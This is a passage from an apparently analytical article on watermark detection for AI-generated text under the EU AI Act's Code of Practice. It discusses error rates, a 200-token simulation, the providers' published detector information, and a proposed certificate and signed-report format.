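PPC Land adds that signatories must offer a free detection service that does not retain what users submit. But the Code lets a provider restrict access to a text detector if its results could mislead. The provider must still give useful access to verified experts with a legitimate need, and must lift the restriction once sufficiently reliable methods become established. Delbianco and colleagues see an awkward incentive in this exception, because a provider with a poor detector has a better case for keeping it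 private.

Neither Article 50(2) nor the Commission's page on the Code sets a maximum false positive rate or a minimum detection power. Delbianco and colleagues, who review the Act, the Code and the Commission's guidelines, describe duties to test and document but find no single statutory threshold for compliance. So neither a provider seeking approval for a 1% false positive rate nor a wrongly flagged person seeking a stricter limit can rely on these provisions.

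### Two hundred tokens in a simulation

The Code sets a threshold of 200 tokens for text, the length from which a provider must add a watermark. Readers could easily mistake it for a length at which detection works. Search Engine Journal reports that the Code's glossary calls anything shorter "very short text" and states that the cutoff is expected to fall as methods improve.

In Delbianco and colleagues' simulation, about two-thirds of watermarked 200-token texts received an inconclusive verdict after a tenth of their tokens were randomly replaced. The table compares those results with the verdicts that unwatermarked texts would receive, estimated with a normal approximation.

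| Verdict | Marked texts | Unmarked texts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark supported | 24% | 1% | 24 |
| Inconclusive | 66% | 38% | 1.8 |
| Watermark not supported | 10% | 61% | 0.16 |

An inconclusive verdict is slight evidence for a watermark, with a ratio of 1.8, but far too weak to support an accusation. The procedure meets its guarantees on both kinds of error, yet it gives an inconclusive verdict for most marked texts of this length.

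The simulation also gave the detector an advantage it would lack in practice, because its calibration texts were edited as much as the test texts. If the provider had calibrated on unedited texts, the cutoff for ruling out the watermark would be higher, and by the same approximation the detector would wrongly rule it out for about 42% of the edited watermarked texts instead of 10%.

Commercial watermarks provide more evidence per token than this one. At a 1% target, OpenAI's detector finds about 80% of unedited 200-token passages on psychology, while the simulated watermark would reach about 63%. Mistral reports detecting 91% to 95% of 256-token responses at a stricter 0.1% target. So the two-thirds figure probably overstates the problem for current products. Even so, a provider can satisfy the marking rule with a text that its detector cannot classify.

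### What the providers have published

By early December 2026, the three largest providers of watermarked text had published very different amounts about their detectors.

| Provider | Where its text watermark applies | Who can use the detector | Error rates on its own pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organizations and selected enterprises, in a private preview | None |
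| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; API customers who turn it on | Approved researchers and expert organizations, case by case | Detection power at a 1% target |
| Google | Gemini | Developers can run the published code on their own models | Left to whoever sets the thresholds |

Anthropic's list of eligible organizations includes regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organizations. Anthropic describes a detected mark as a signal that is "not fully conclusive". That is a fair warning, but it does not help a reader judge how often the signal is wrong.

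Google's documentation concerns the public code, whose thresholds developers set themselves, so it gives no error rate for the detector that Google runs.

In its announcement, OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. Rijo reports that OpenAI keeps the detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics than for psychology. In a test on 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%.

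With four preceding tokens in the seed, the earlier formula predicts that evenly scattered replacements would do even more damage, causing a fall to about 45% and then 7%. The formula assumes that every text has an equally strong mark and that edits fall at random, and real texts probably depart from both assumptions. Both sets of numbers indicate that a modest amount of rewording can defeat this watermark.

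The 1% false positive rate in OpenAI's figures is a target. To show that the detector meets it, OpenAI would have to measure the rate for the key in use on several kinds of unmarked text. Dao and colleagues found some bad keys in their rebuilt version, and only OpenAI can check whether its own key has the same problem.

These access rules also mean that a school may qualify for a detector that its students cannot use. A student who disputes a flag then cannot repeat the test and has to rely on what the provider's report contains.

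### What a certificate and a report should contain

Delbianco and colleagues propose two documents. The provider would publish a certificate before deployment, describing how the detector performs and where it has not been shown to work. This would be a technical disclosure, with no official status under EU law. The main fields are:

| Field | What the provider discloses |
|---|---|
| System | Versions of the model, sampler, tokenizer and detector, and the period in which each key applies |
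| Population | Languages, subjects, lengths, entropy, sampling settings and exclusions |
| Labels | How the provider established which test texts carried the watermark |
| Quality | Human preferences, task scores, diversity and speed |
| Robustness | False positives, detection power and inconclusive results after named kinds of editing |
| Calibration | Sample sizes, both error limits, variation between samples and an expiry date |
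| Access | How outsiders can query the detector, and when the provider will retire it |
| Security | Who holds the key, and the results of forgery and removal tests |
| Monitoring | How the provider looks for drift, and what it does on finding any |

The detector would then issue a signed report for each text. The report would identify the versions and key used, the time of the test, and the text's length and cell. It would also give the raw score, both calibrated p-values with their limits and sample sizes, the verdict in words, any warnings, and whether the text is within the certificate's scope.

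The report would include a cryptographic hash of the exact text, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. A student could use it to confirm that the university tested the essay as submitted. The digital signature shows that the report came from the provider and that nobody changed it afterwards, but neither the hash nor the signature shows that the verdict is correct.

Some parts of the report would be harder to trust than others. For example, a statement that a text is "in scope" may rest on a guess about how heavily someone edited it. The proposed minimum contents also omit the number of other texts or detectors the user tried. A provider could count its own queries without storing any texts, but only the user can disclose searches across several providers.

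Dao and colleagues also recommend that developers report false positive rates for many keys on several datasets, the performance of a single key, and the calibration data if the detector uses any. The spread across keys shows how risky it is for a provider to replace its key with a newly drawn one. The result for the key in use shows whether that key happens to perform badly. An average over keys hides both, and a calibrated rate is hard to interpret if readers don't know whether the calibration sample contained code, court opinions or only web pages.

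These figures fit naturally under robustness and calibration in Delbianco and colleagues' certificate. Publishing the current key's false positive rate on ten public datasets should reveal very little about the key, so secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the rate.

The provider must also have fixed the threshold in advance, since a text like the earlier one with 75 green tokens passes the 1% threshold but not the PAC threshold. An honest report would give the p-value, the threshold, the text's length and the name of the provider whose watermark was tested for. To find out whether the student generated, translated or quoted the passage, the university would have to look at drafts and notes and ask the student.
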